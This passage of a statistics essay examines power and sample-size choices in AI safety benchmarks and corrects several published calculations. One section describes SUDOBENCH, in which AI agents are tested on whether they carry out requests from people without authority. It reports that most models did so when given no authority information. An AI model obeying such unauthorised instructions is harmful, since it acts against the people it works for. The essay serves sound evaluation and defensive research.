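Harm categories fall between these two cases. Ten queries per category give 210 judgments per context, and if those were independent, the minimum detectable effect would be an h of 0.27, for example 50% against 64%. But adding raters only gives a more precise estimate of what people think of the same ten requests, so a claim about fraud in general, for example, still rests on ten requests. The category of child-related crimes cannot show any effect of context because, according to the *CASE-Bench* repository,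 its queries carry the label "unsafe" in every context, a policy that follows SORRY-Bench.

The number of different people who supply the judgments also affects power. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) calculated power for a study of 100 documents with three judgments for each summary, varying only the total number of annotators, from 3 to 75. Power dropped sharply when there were few annotators, even though the number of judgments stayed the same. If one strict rater marks 200 items, all 200 marks reflect that person's strictness.

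### The cost of guessing too high

Suppose an evaluator assumes a large effect (h = 0.8) for a single query and recruits the 25 raters per context that the formula requires. The next table uses the normal approximation to show what happens if the true effect is smaller.

| True effect (h) | Example: share who say "safe" | Power with 25 raters per context | Average significant estimate of h |
|---|---|---|---|
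| 0.2 | 30% against 40% | 11% | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 30% against 54% | 42% | 0.76 |
| 0.8 | 30% against 69% | 81% | 0.90 |

With 21 raters per context the power is lower still, at 10%, 37% and 74%.

In the middle row, the change of context turns a clear majority against answering into a narrow majority for it. Most people would call that an important difference, yet with 21 raters per context the study would fail to detect it more than half the time. Reaching 80% power would take 63 raters per context, which raises the total for all 900 items from 18,900 judgments to 56,700. Because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, an optimistic guess about the effect saves a lot of money, which is a reason to examine it closely.

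The second problem is the exaggeration that Card and colleagues warn of, shown in the last column of the table. With 25 raters per context, an observed difference is significant only if h reaches 0.55, for example when the rate is 30% in one context and at least 57% in the other. If the true effect is 0.5, only studies that overestimate it reach significance, and their estimates average 0.76. If the true effect is 0.2, the significant estimates are on average 3.4 times too large, and about 3.5% of them point in the wrong direction. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin call these type M (magnitude) and type S (sign) errors. Both become rare as power rises, and at 81% power the exaggeration is only 12%.

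A significant estimate of 0.76 would not show that an evaluator was right to assume an effect of 0.8. If the true effect were 0.5, the estimates from studies that reached significance would also average 0.76. Even if it were 0.2, they would average 0.69.

Some researchers try to settle the matter by putting the observed effect back into the power formula. Power calculated this way depends only on the p-value, so it adds no information about the true effect. A result with p = 0.05 always has an "observed power" of 50%, and one with p = 0.005 always has 80%.

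*CASE-Bench* allows a better check than most studies do, because its repository holds every rater's verdict and the share who chose "safe" for each query and context. Anyone with access can average the shift over all 450 queries, including those where context made little difference. Selection does not inflate that average, because the insignificant results are included. Reporting only the queries or categories with the largest shifts would still exaggerate the effect.

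### Starting from the smallest effect that matters

A precedent is only one way to choose an effect size. *Sample Size Justification* (Lakens, 2022) describes six approaches to justifying a sample size: measuring almost the entire population, working within a resource limit, calculating power, aiming for a certain precision, following a rule of thumb, or admitting that there is no justification. Measuring almost the entire population is of little use for harm categories, because nobody can list every harmful request. For power calculations, the paper's online planning form recommends using the smallest effect of interest, and using an expected effect only if the researcher cannot specify that.

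Researchers can choose the smallest effect of interest without an earlier study, because it depends on which differences matter for the decision, not on a forecast. They may disagree about which differences matter, but that is more useful to debate than an unknown effect size. For a benchmark like *CASE-Bench*, one defensible choice would be a shift from 40% of raters saying "safe" to 60%. That shift reverses the majority verdict by a margin that is hard to dismiss, and a model that gave the same answer in both contexts would disagree with most raters in one of them. It has an h of 0.40 and requires 97 raters per context, or 87,300 judgments for the full set. Someone who thinks only reversals from 30% to 70% or larger matter can defend using about 21 raters per context.

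A smallest effect of interest also gives a meaning to negative results. *Simulation-Based Power Analyses for the Smallest Effect Size of Interest* covers two tests that use it. A minimum-effect test checks whether the true effect is larger than the smallest one of interest, and an equivalence test checks whether it is too small to matter. The usual equivalence test succeeds when the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the limits. With 21 raters per context, that interval extends 0.51 on either side of the estimate, so it cannot fit inside limits of ±0.40 even if the two groups give identical answers. By that standard, *CASE-Bench* can identify queries for which context matters a lot, but it cannot show for any single query that context is irrelevant. Showing this with 80% power would take 106 raters per context if there were truly no difference.

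Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the Smallest Effect Size of Interest*, gave 57 memory researchers materials for setting such a threshold, and most of them managed to set one. This result addresses the common objection that researchers do not know how. Safety evaluators may find it easier, because a rate of harmful answers has a plainer meaning than a score on a memory test. However, Bartlett and Charles, in *Power to the People*, observe that researchers who report a power analysis often give no reason for the smallest effect they chose, or leave out details needed to repeat the calculation.

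A harder problem is that the threshold can require a sample nobody will pay for. The evaluator then at least knows before starting that the study will probably not answer the question, and can test fewer queries with more raters each. Testing 97 queries in both contexts with 97 raters each takes about as many judgments as testing 450 queries with 21 raters each.

### Small, medium and large

The easiest choice for a planner with no basis for an expected effect size is one of Cohen's labels, for example writing that the study has 80% power to detect a large effect. Cohen offered the values behind these labels as a fallback for researchers with nothing better, not as a measure of harm. A large effect in Cohen's terms can be a shift from 30% to 69% in raters' opinions, or a rise from 1% to 25% in the rate at which a model helps someone plan an attack. No developer would choose the second as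 the size of difference a study should look for.

Primbs et al. (2022) argue that effects should be judged in relative rather than absolute terms. Responding to colleagues who had defended the importance of small effects, they insist that such a claim needs evidence, or at least reasoning that could be proved wrong. The same demand applies to a planner who assumes a "large" effect. In a sense this planner has not used a power analysis, because the label determines the sample size before the calculation starts. On Lakens's list, the choice belongs with rules of thumb. *Power to Detect What?* gives 20 observations per group as an example of the rules that psychologists have been trying to replace, because small samples have made published findings less accurate and harder to replicate. Assuming a conventional large effect leads to 25 per group, which is close to that rule.

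*CASE-Bench* gives each query one context written to make the answer safe and another written to make it unsafe. Most people presumably see the difference between a security trainer and a fraudster, so it is reasonable to expect a large effect. But this argument holds best for queries whose answer nobody doubts. A developer would most like to know what people think about the queries on which context moves opinion by 15 or 20 points, and a study designed to detect large effects will usually miss differences of that size.

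The label "medium" has the same weakness. Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026) studied what language models can infer about teenagers' mental health from their private messages in *Seeing Is Not Knowing*. Eighty adolescents donated their Instagram conversations and filled in eight questionnaires on subjects such as discrimination, sleep and social support. The researchers had ten models predict the answers. To see where the models went wrong, they wanted to read a sample of the reasoning traces, the text a model writes before it gives its answer.

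Ding and colleagues chose the number of traces with a chi-square power calculation. Eight questionnaire subjects give 7 degrees of freedom, and with α at 0.05, power at 0.90 and a medium effect of w = 0.30, they correctly calculated 204 traces. At the more usual power of 0.80, the result would have been 160. The assumed effect size matters much more. At 0.90 power, a large effect needs 74 traces and a small one about 1,830, and they could have justified any number in that range by assuming a different effect size.

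The researchers acknowledge that they used the calculation only as a benchmark for the size of a corpus they would read closely, and that they ran no significance test on it. This leaves little justification for the figure of 204. The formula gives the number of independent observations needed to detect unequal rates across categories, whereas close reading requires enough traces to include the main kinds of mistake. The traces were also not independent, since they came from 80 people and ten models, and the researchers deliberately took half from the more accurate predictions and half from the less accurate ones. The corpus contains about 25 traces per subject, which may be plenty for close reading, but the researchers could have justified its size better by reporting how often new kinds of reasoning kept turning up.

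The study of a mental-health safety layer in the next section also had no precedent, but it assumed a small effect rather than a large one.

### Pilot studies and borrowed data

If the evaluator replaces the guessed effect in the formula with an estimate from a small pilot study, that estimate will be very imprecise. With ten raters per context, the standard error of h is 0.45. If the true effect is 0.5, a quarter of such pilots will give an estimate of 0.8 or more, and the main study will then have at most 25 raters per context and at most 42% power.

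Pilots that underestimate the effect do not cancel this out, because researchers respond to them differently. When a pilot finds almost no effect, the calculated sample size is enormous, and many researchers will drop the project or change the materials. If they continue only when the pilot estimate is above the true value of 0.5, the remaining estimates average 0.86. Planning the main study around that average gives 22 raters per context and 38% power, even though no one has acted dishonestly.

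A pilot with ten raters per context is too small for a planner to take the more cautious approach of using the lower end of its confidence interval as the effect size. With an estimate of 0.8, the 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 1.7, and a lower end below zero can't be used to set a sample size. Measuring h to within 0.2 either way takes 193 raters per context, three times as many as the main study would need to detect an effect of 0.5, so a pilot large enough to supply the effect size makes the main study unnecessary.

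Pilots are still worth running for other reasons. They show whether raters understand the instructions and how long each item takes, and they give a first estimate of the baseline rate, which is used to calculate the sample size.

Evaluators can estimate some of these quantities for free, and from much larger samples, by using data that other researchers have released. For SORRY-Bench, for example, Xie and colleagues released 7,200 individual human-labelled answers from 31 models. An evaluator could use them to estimate how much the failure rate varies between queries in a category, or how often two models fail on the same query. The sample-size formula includes these quantities as well as the effect size, and they probably carry over between benchmarks better than effect sizes do.

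The effect size is harder to take from an earlier study. The SORRY-Bench labels record whether a model complied with a request, with no change of context, so Sun and colleagues could not have used them to estimate how much context would change their raters' judgments. Later studies can use *CASE-Bench*, which provides individual verdicts for 450 pairs of contexts, although users must first get permission to use the SORRY-Bench queries. Another comparison is available in *Safe for Whom?*, by Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, which covers personal advice on matters such as health and finance. In that study, evaluators who did not know the user's circumstances rated identical answers as safer than evaluators who did.

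Anyone who plans from such sources should use the spread of effects as well as the average. If half the queries in a released data set shift by less than the mean, a study designed to detect the mean shift has less than its nominal power for those queries. Taking the effect from complete data is also safer than taking it from the significant results in a paper, for the reason given above.

### When the budget sets the number

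Many samples are as large as the budget allows, and Lakens accepts this as a justification if the researcher says so. Researchers usually leave out the minimum detectable effect, however. "We could afford 21 raters per item, which gives 80% power to detect a shift from 30% to 72%" is a complete and honest account of a sample size. It requires no guess about the true effect, and readers who care about smaller shifts can see that they shouldn't rely on a negative result.

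*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) comes close to this form. It tests whether language models that serve as safety judges change their verdicts when someone alters the grading instructions or adds irrelevant material. The paper reports that its first data set, with 300 items, has more than 85% power to detect a flip rate of 5%. The second, with 200 items, has 80% power to detect a rate of 7%, which the paper treats as good enough for a replication. To allow a planned comparison, half of the 300 items are ambiguous, meaning that human labels differ between a strict and a lenient standard. Such items make up only about a tenth of the source benchmark, so a random sample would have contained about 30 of them, too few to analyse separately.

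Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, put 44 questions about vitamin D deficiency in children to five chatbots, once each. Five health professionals marked the 220 answers. Instead of assuming a large effect as CASE-Bench did, the researchers made no formal power calculation, partly because no reliable estimates of the effect size existed for this setting. They treated the 44 questions as the sample instead of the 220 answers, since all five chatbots answered the same questions.

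The raters judged 20 of the 220 answers (9.1%) unsafe. ChatGPT had the lowest rate, with 2 unsafe answers in 44, and Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance, had the highest, with 6. Cochran's Q test, which extends McNemar's test to more than two conditions, gave p = 0.448 across the five chatbots. Shi and colleagues warn that this result does not show that the chatbots are equally safe, and that the study was poorly suited to detecting small differences.

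The warning is right, and it could have been much more specific without any earlier estimate. The widest gap is between ChatGPT, which failed on 2 questions, and Doubao, which failed on 6. Pairing helps most if Doubao failed on both of the questions that ChatGPT did, so that the two differ only on the four questions where Doubao alone failed. The exact McNemar p-value is then 0.125. If the failures do not overlap, it is 0.29. No arrangement of these failures could have made the gap significant, even before a correction for ten pairs of chatbots.

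The minimum detectable effect, which can be calculated before a study, leads to the same conclusion. If one chatbot has a true unsafe rate of 4.5%, 44 questions give 80% power only when the other's rate is at least 22% to 27%, depending on how much their failures overlap. A parent would want to know if a chatbot gives harmful advice twice as often as its rival, but this design could not reliably detect one that does so four times as often. Shi and colleagues had no precedent from which to predict the effect, but they could still have calculated how large an effect 44 questions could detect.

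The questions were also spread unevenly over nine topics. Nine concern symptoms and eight concern doses for prevention, but only one concerns overdose and drug interactions and only one concerns emergency care. A wrong answer could do the most damage on these last two topics, and the study has only five answers for each, one from every chatbot. The study did find clear differences in accuracy and readability, but it measured these with graded scores, which carry more information than a verdict of safe or unsafe.

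### Looking at the data midway

An evaluator who is unsure whether to assume a large or a medium effect can collect part of the sample, look at it and then decide how much more to collect. This is practical because raters recruited online arrive within hours.

The safest way to look at the data partway through is to check only the overall rate across both contexts, without seeing which context each verdict belongs to. If that rate differs from the one assumed, the evaluator corrects the planned sample size. This barely changes the risk of a false positive, but it doesn't show how large the effect is.

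Looking at the difference is riskier. Someone who tests at the halfway point and again at the end, and accepts p < 0.05 either time, has a false-alarm rate of about 8% instead of 5%. Lowering the threshold to p < 0.029 for each test brings the overall rate back to 5%.

Under that rule, a planner who wants 80% power for an h of 0.5 needs up to 70 raters per context, compared with 63 for a design with a single test at the end. The first test comes after 35 raters. If the effect is really 0.8, the study has an 88% chance of stopping there and uses 39 raters per context on average. If the effect is 0.5, it stops early about half the time and uses 54 on average. Across a benchmark with hundreds of queries, this saves many raters, because only the queries still unsettled after the first round need more.

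The stopping rule, including the maximum sample, has to be written down before the first verdict comes in. Comparisons that stop early tend to overestimate the effect, for the same reason that significant results from small studies do, so anyone planning a later study should adjust these estimates before using them.

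## A mental-health safety layer: a small effect and 197 conversations

A planner with no earlier data can also assume a small effect. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) did this in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, which tested software that steers a chatbot's replies once a user seems at risk of suicide, self-harm or hurting someone else. They had no pilot data and found no published rates of good crisis responses for models with an added safety layer. They set the smallest clinically meaningful effect at h = 0.20, which is roughly a rise in good responses from 50% to 60%, or from 90% to 95%. They calculated that detecting it required at least 197 conversations containing risk for each language model. They give no clinical reason for choosing 0.20, which is also Cohen's conventional value for a small effect.

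The safety layer works outside the language model, in three stages. A small classifier reads each user message together with the conversation so far and flags possible risk. A second model checks the flag to rule out figures of speech and accounts of past events. If it confirms the risk, the software adds instructions to the prompt, for example to acknowledge the danger and suggest a crisis line.

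Areias and colleagues tested the layer with GPT-5-chat and Qwen3.5-27B. Each model talked to simulated patients, played by another language model from 200 invented profiles based on real Reddit posts. At the first confirmed risk, the conversation split into two versions, one continuing with the layer and one without. Five licensed psychologists, who did not know that the study compared two conditions, rated the model's response to the risk as proper, too weak, excessive or absent. Both versions had the same patient and the same history up to the split, so easier patients can't explain a difference between the conditions.

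### What McNemar's test counts

To calculate the sample size, the researchers reduced the four ratings to two, proper or not, and chose McNemar's test. Take 200 invented conversations:

| | Proper with the layer | Not proper with the layer |
|---|---|---|
| **Proper without the layer** | 85 | 15 |
| **Not proper without the layer** | 35 | 65 |

The model responds properly in 100 of the 200 conversations (50%) without the layer and 120 (60%) with it. Since 85 conversations went well both times and 65 went badly both times, the difference comes entirely from the 50 whose rating changed. Of these, 35 went well only with the layer and 15 only without it, which gives a difference of (35 − 15)/200, or 10 percentage points.

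If the layer had no effect, a changed rating would be equally likely to get worse or better. McNemar's test therefore treats the changed ratings as fair coin tosses. The SAS documentation describes the usual version as equivalent to testing whether a single proportion is 0.5. Fifty fair tosses split 35 to 15 or more unevenly about 0.7% of the time, so p = 0.007.

If 60 conversations had improved and 40 had worsened, the rates would still be 50% and 60%, but the p-value would be 0.057. The required sample therefore depends on both the gap between the rates and how many ratings change.

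### The correlation hidden in 197

Give each conversation a score D of 1 if the layer improves its rating, −1 if the layer makes it worse and 0 if nothing changes. The average of D is the gap δ. The number of conversations required, in the form that Kotawala uses, is

N = (zα + zβ)²·Var(D) / δ²

Var(D) = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and ρ is the correlation between the paired ratings. The higher the correlation, the fewer ratings change and the smaller the variance. For a rise from 50% to 60%, which has an h of 0.20, the formula gives:

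| Correlation | Conversations with different ratings | Conversations needed | Power with 197 | Power with 132 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 385 | 52% | 37% |
| 0.3 | 35% | 269 | 67% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 192 | 81% | 64% |

The figure of 197 matches a different formula, (zα + zβ)²/h², which gives 7.85/0.04 = 196.2. That formula is for comparing one sample with a fixed rate and has no correlation term. When the effect is small, a paired comparison requires roughly 2(1 − ρ)(zα + zβ)²/h². The two formulas agree only when ρ is 0.5, so using 197 for a paired comparison amounts to assuming a correlation of about 0.5.

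Cohen's h alone is not enough to plan a McNemar test. The Stata command for this test takes the proportions instead. In its manual's first example, 10% of pairs change in one direction and 20% in the other. This is also a ten-point gap, and the formula above gives 228 pairs.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for some evaluations. Kotawala measured correlations from 0.46 to 0.81 among the closest pairs of models on three reasoning and knowledge tests. For models ranked next to each other in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, the correlations were between 0.45 and 0.99, with the highest among closely related models. Those tests have fixed correct answers, whereas rating a crisis response depends on judgement. The psychologists agreed only moderately about the same transcript (Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level,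 was 0.43). Ratings of two different transcripts may well correlate less than 0.5, although having the same psychologists rate both versions helps raise the correlation.

Areias and colleagues call their number conservative because the planned analysis keeps all four rating categories, and reducing them to two loses information. Three to five psychologists also rated each conversation, which makes the comparison more precise than a single rating would. But the researchers do not estimate how much either feature reduces the number of conversations needed, and the reduction may not make up the difference between 197 and 269 or 385.

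### Fewer conversations and a larger effect

The study did not reach 197 conversations per model. Its total of 499 risk-containing conversations counts the versions with and without the layer separately. With the layer on, there were 264, an average of 132 per model. A shortfall was almost certain because the researchers drew the patient stories equally from self-harm, harm to others and safe situations, so only about 133 of the 200 profiles could be expected to produce a risky conversation. A sample of 132 conversations gives between 37% and 64% power for the effect the study was planned to detect (last column of the table).

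The shortfall did little damage because the effect was much larger than the planned minimum:

| Model | Proper response without the layer | With the layer | Increase (95% credible interval) | Cohen's h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 62.9% | 88.5% | 25.6 points (7.2 to 50.0) | 0.62 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.3% | 87.5% | 59.2 points (39.3 to 73.5) | 1.30 |

These rates come from a statistical model that allows for differences between psychologists and between conversations. For a true increase as large as GPT-5-chat's, about 40 pairs would have been enough even without correlation. Planning for a small effect can waste effort, but it avoids the exaggerated estimates that result from planning for a larger effect than the true one.

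The interval for GPT-5-chat is wide, however. Its lower end is a rise of 7.2 points from a baseline of 62.9%, which gives an h of 0.15, below the study's own threshold for a meaningful effect. There is strong evidence that the layer helps GPT-5-chat, but weaker evidence that it helps enough to matter clinically. For Qwen3.5-27B, even the lower end of the interval is far above the threshold.

The psychologists rated responses only in conversations they judged to contain risk, so the results leave out the harm of false alarms. The layer flagged about 15% of the safe conversations. Nine of the ten researchers work for Sword Health, which sponsored the study, and every patient was simulated. A larger sample would not have helped with any of these problems.

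### The missing factor of two

Kotawala describes an error that evaluators can make when they have only a formula for independent samples and multiply its result by 1 − ρ to account for pairing. This adjustment works if the formula includes the sampling variance of both groups. If it includes only one group's variance, the calculated sample size is about half what it should be.

In Kotawala's example, two models have accuracies of 65% and 60%, and their answers correlate at 0.30. The paired formula requires 1,028 questions. The formula for two independent samples gives 1,471 per group, and multiplying by 0.7 gives 1,030, which is close to the paired result. Without the factor of 2, the independent-samples formula gives 736, and multiplying by 0.7 gives 515. A study with 515 questions would have 51% power instead of 80%.

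The mental-health study's figure of 197 conversations seems to reflect a similar error to this one, but without the adjustment for correlation. If the paired ratings were uncorrelated, the study would need twice as many conversations.

Kotawala's algebra is correct, and the ratio between the two answers is very close to one half when the gap is small. Across 40 real pairs of models, the median ratio was 0.5002. The paired formula also worked when Kotawala tested it on three of these pairs by repeatedly drawing samples of the recommended size from the real answers. McNemar's test reached significance in 80% to 83% of these samples, compared with 69% to 72% when the samples had 20% fewer questions.

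Kotawala's table of calculators is less reliable. It lists 736 as the result for this example from Cohen's 1988 textbook, the program G\*Power and the pwr package for R. The software library statsmodels gives 1,471.

The entry for pwr, 736, does not match the package's documentation. Champely explains in *Power calculation for two proportions (same sample sizes)* that pwr.2p.test compares two samples of equal size, and that its n is the number of observations in each. With 736 observations in each sample, the power is only 51%, so the function should return about 1,471 for 80% power. pwr's *Basic Functions for Power Analysis* (2020) lists a separate function, pwr.p.test, for a single proportion. That function would return 736, so confusing the two would explain the entry.

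The same objection applies to the entry for G*Power (2017), which the table describes as a test of two proportions. The program's manual also describes a separate procedure for McNemar's test, so users don't need to adjust an unpaired result.

The error is real, but the tools probably lead users into it less often than the table suggests. Kotawala does not claim to have found it in published evaluations of language models. Evaluators can check their calculator by entering h = 0.2 with a two-sided α of 0.05 and power of 0.80. A function for two independent samples should return 392 or 393 per group. If it returns 197, the calculator is comparing one sample with a fixed rate.

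### Forty-five pairs per comparison

Some evaluations report what their paired samples can detect. *SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents, meaning language models that act through tools such as email, follow only instructions that someone had the authority to give. It has 45 scenario pairs in each of three families of attack. Both scenarios in a pair contain the same request, but it is authorised in only one. A model passes the pair if it carries out the authorised request but not the unauthorised one.

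The researchers ran ten models on these scenario pairs with no information about who had authority, and then with three different amounts of that information. For each model and attack family, they used McNemar's test to compare each of the three informed conditions with the uninformed one, which gave 90 comparisons of 45 scenario pairs each. The average pass rate rose from 5.8% with no information to 49.3% with all of it. Of the 90 differences, 63 were significant at 0.05, and 51 remained significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 90.

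Samples of 45 were enough here because the effects were so large. The significant differences ranged from 16 to 69 percentage points.

Siu and colleagues also report a minimum detectable effect for every comparison, which few evaluations do. The values range from 12.4 to 35.5 points, but are infinite where five or fewer outcomes changed because, as in the SORRY-Bench example, five changes cannot reach significance. Six changes can, but only if they all go the same way. For an 80% chance of that, each of the six changes must have a 96% chance of going in the same direction, which corresponds to a difference of 12.4 points in 45 pairs.

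These values are hard to use for planning because they depend on how many outcomes changed in the actual results. Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro who had written each document changed 31 outcomes in the family that this information was meant to help with, and the reported minimum is 35.5 points. For DeepSeek V3.2 in another family, the same information changed six outcomes, and the reported minimum is 12.4 points. Both comparisons used 45 scenario pairs. A larger true effect changes more outcomes and so tends to raise the reported minimum. Where the reported minimum is infinite, the test could still have detected a large effect, because a large effect would have changed more than five outcomes.

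Siu and colleagues describe the minimum as fixed at the design stage, but nobody can know the number of changes before running the models, so a calculation made in advance has to assume it. With a baseline pass rate of 6%, 45 pairs give 80% power to detect a rise of about 17 percentage points if every change is an improvement. The minimum is about 25 points if passing under one condition is unrelated to passing under the other.

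The scenarios are not a random sample, and Siu and colleagues limit their conclusions to this set. Chance still affects the results because a model may act differently when it gets the same scenario again. If the p-values are read as testing against this variation, a significant result means that the information changed the model's behaviour on these scenarios by more than the variation would explain. It does not show how the model would behave on newly written scenarios.

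### Two categories share no prompts

In the formula for Var(D), the term with ρ subtracts the variance due to prompt difficulty shared by both conditions. Two harm categories have no prompts in common, so there is no shared variance to subtract. Comparing them therefore requires the larger, independent samples, even if the same model answered every prompt on the same day.

Suppose a model passes half the scenarios in a SudoBench family of 45. If paired outcomes correlate at 0.5, running the same scenarios under a new condition can reliably detect a rise to about 70%. A second family of 45 would need a pass rate of about 78% for a test to detect the difference between families as reliably.

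The same limit applies to the two kinds of risk in the mental-health study. The layer detected 91% of the 148 self-harm conversations and 92% of the 116 that involved harm to others. If these were independent samples, the smallest drop that a comparison could reliably detect would be from 91% to about 79%. The smallest detectable drop is probably larger, because both language models talked to patients with the same profiles. The similar rates do not show that the layer detects both risks equally well.

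A developer may instead want to know whether the layer improves responses more for self-harm than for harm to others. The improvement in each category comes from a paired comparison, but the two categories use different conversations, so the variances of the two improvements add. With a correlation of 0.5 and rates near 50%, detecting a ten-point improvement within one category takes about 190 conversations. Detecting a ten-point difference between the improvements in two categories takes about 385 conversations in each, or four times as many in total.

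Categories can also affect a paired comparison of two models' overall scores. On MMLU-Pro, the models ranked fourth and fifth were 6.6 points apart, and 433 questions would have been enough to detect that gap if questions were independent. But the gap was concentrated in a few of the test's 14 subjects. When Kotawala treated those 14 as a sample from a wider range of subjects, the requirement rose to 13,621 questions, more than the 12,032 in the test. A safety evaluator needs this correction for a claim about harmful requests in general, but not for one about a fixed list of harm categories mixed in fixed proportions. A benchmark with few categories gives little basis for the general claim.

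An evaluator who mainly wants to compare categories can write matched prompts, for example by turning one patient's story into a self-harm version and a harm-to-others version. Matching reduces the number of prompts needed only if the shared story makes the model's two verdicts similar, so it is worth measuring their correlation on a first batch before reducing the sample.

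## Ten harm domains across 20 models: testing every pair of categories

An evaluator who runs many models on the same benchmark can compare categories using each model's score in each category. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2026) did this for 20 commercial models and ten harm categories, which the paper calls domains.

Contreras works at Aymara, a company whose software writes and grades safety tests. For each domain, the software generated 25 prompts meant to provoke violations of a written policy, such as a ban on giving medical, legal or financial advice without a clear disclaimer. The AI model that wrote the prompts also marked the answers safe or unsafe. Contreras then dropped 24 prompts whose answers the model seemed to have marked inconsistently. A human rater checked 226 of the 4,520 remaining answers and agreed with the model on 93% of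 those checked.

The safety score is the percentage of answers marked safe, which equals 100% minus the unsafe-response rate. The last column of the table lists the pairs of domains that do not differ significantly, and each pair appears only once.

| Domain | Prompts | Mean score | Standard deviation across models | Lower-scoring domains that do not differ from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 22 | 95.7% | 6.7 | Malicious use, hate speech, illegal activities, self-harm |
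| Malicious use | 25 | 91.8% | 9.0 | Hate speech, illegal activities, self-harm, copyright |
| Hate speech and bias | 22 | 91.1% | 10.1 | Illegal activities, self-harm, copyright, child and animal abuse |
| Illegal activities | 25 | 84.6% | 14.2 | Self-harm, copyright, child and animal abuse |
| Self-harm | 22 | 79.5% | 16.3 | Copyright, child and animal abuse |
| Copyright | 22 | 76.6% | 21.0 | Child and animal abuse |
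| Child and animal abuse | 23 | 75.0% | 16.9 | Sexual content |
| Sexual content | 23 | 60.0% | 24.9 | Professional advice |
| Professional advice | 20 | 53.8% | 19.5 | None |
| Privacy and impersonation | 22 | 24.3% | 11.4 | – |

The other 25 of the 45 pairs differ.

### Analysis of variance and Tukey's method

Analysis of variance (ANOVA) tests whether several averages differ by more than chance would explain. It compares two estimates of the variance of the models' scores within a domain.

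The first estimate is the average of the variances of the 20 scores within each domain. It is about 255, a standard deviation of 16 points. The second estimate is 20 times the variance of the ten domain means. If all domains had the same true mean, this should also be about 255, because an average of 20 scores would have one twentieth of the variance of a single score. It is about 9,550. The ratio of the second estimate to the first, called F, is 37.4. With ten groups of 20 scores, any F above about 1.9 is significant at 0.05.

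Tukey's method then tests which domains differ, using a single margin for all 45 pairs. The margin is based on the gap between the highest and lowest of the ten means, because no other pair can be further apart. If the domains did not truly differ, that gap would exceed 4.53 standard errors in only 5% of studies. The standard error of a domain mean is 16/√20, or 3.57 points, so two domains differ significantly if their means are more than 4.53 × 3.57 = 16.2 points apart.

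A single comparison planned in advance would need an observed gap of only 10 points to be significant, and a Bonferroni correction for 45 tests would require 16.7. With Tukey's method, the true gap between two particular domains has to be about 20 points to have an 80% chance of being detected.

Privacy differs significantly from all nine other domains. Contreras's text makes exceptions of professional advice and sexual content, but the paper's table lists both differences as significant, with gaps of 29 and 36 points. The text also describes misinformation, malicious use and hate speech as a top tier. Those three don't differ significantly from one another, but none of them differs significantly from illegal activities or self-harm either, so the data don't show where such a tier would end.

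Two pairs fall just short of significance. Misinformation is 16.1 points above self-harm, and hate speech is 16.1 points above child and animal abuse, each with a corrected p-value of 0.052. Results this close depend on the assumption that scores vary equally in every domain, but the standard deviations range from 6.7 to 24.9. Under the Games-Howell test, a version of Tukey's method that uses each pair's own variances, the difference between misinformation and self-harm would be significant. The 16.6-point difference between copyright and sexual content, the two domains with the largest spreads, would no longer be significant.

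### The same models in every domain

The same 20 models appear in every domain, and a cautious model tends to score higher in most of them. The ANOVA above treats the 200 scores as if each domain had been tested on a different set of 20 models. A repeated-measures analysis removes differences in the models' overall scores before comparing domains, much as pairing does for two conditions.

Contreras published every model's average, which is enough to redo the calculation this way. The remaining variance falls from 255 to about 165, and the margin falls from 16.2 to 13.0 points. Five more pairs then differ, for a total of 30: misinformation and self-harm; malicious use and copyright; hate speech and copyright; hate speech and child abuse; and child abuse and sexual content.

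The change matters even more for comparing models. Contreras found a barely significant overall difference among the 20 models (p = 0.04) and no significant difference between any two of them, although their averages ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%. Contreras attributes this to the small number of domains. A bigger reason is that the analysis counted the large differences between domains as noise, so two models' averages had to differ by about 40 points to be significantly different. Removing those differences lowers the threshold to about 21 points, and roughly 30 of the 190 pairs of models then differ significantly.

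Friedman's test also uses the repeated measurements, but it works with ranks and so does not need normally distributed scores. For each model, the evaluator ranks the k domains from 1 to k, and then averages each domain's rank over the N models. *MARS* (2026), a paper on rank statistics, gives the formula as

χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) · [ΣR² − k(k + 1)²/4]

where R is a domain's average rank. If the models show no consistent order, the result is around k − 1. If they all rank the domains identically, it reaches its maximum of N(k − 1), which is 180 for 20 models and ten domains.

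*Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (Downey-Webb, Jogunola and Ajao, 2025) applied Friedman's test to six harm categories and four models under adversarial prompts, and reported χ² = 30.64 (p < 0.001). It then compared pairs of categories using Wilcoxon's signed-rank test with a Bonferroni correction. Wilcoxon's test ranks the paired differences by size and checks whether the positive or the negative ones have the larger total rank.

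With four models and six categories, Friedman's statistic cannot exceed 20, so the paper's higher value cannot have come from treating the models as the unit of observation. The published rates for each model and category give a statistic of about 10.6 after a correction for ties, with an approximate p-value of 0.06. Wilcoxon's test on four models cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.125, yet the paper reports p < 0.001 for malicious use against the category of representation and toxicity. The published rates are all multiples of 1/28 and imply 12 successful attacks out of 112 for malicious use and 3 out of 112 for representation and toxicity. Even if all the answers were independent, Fisher's exact test would give p = 0.03 before any correction. The categories may well differ, but four models provide much weaker evidence of a difference than the reported p-values suggest.

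The number of models therefore limits which differences the follow-up tests can detect. With N models, the smallest possible p-value from a Wilcoxon test is 2/2ᴺ. To pass a Bonferroni threshold, a comparison needs at least 10 models when testing all 15 pairs of six categories, and at least 11 when testing all 45 pairs of ten categories.

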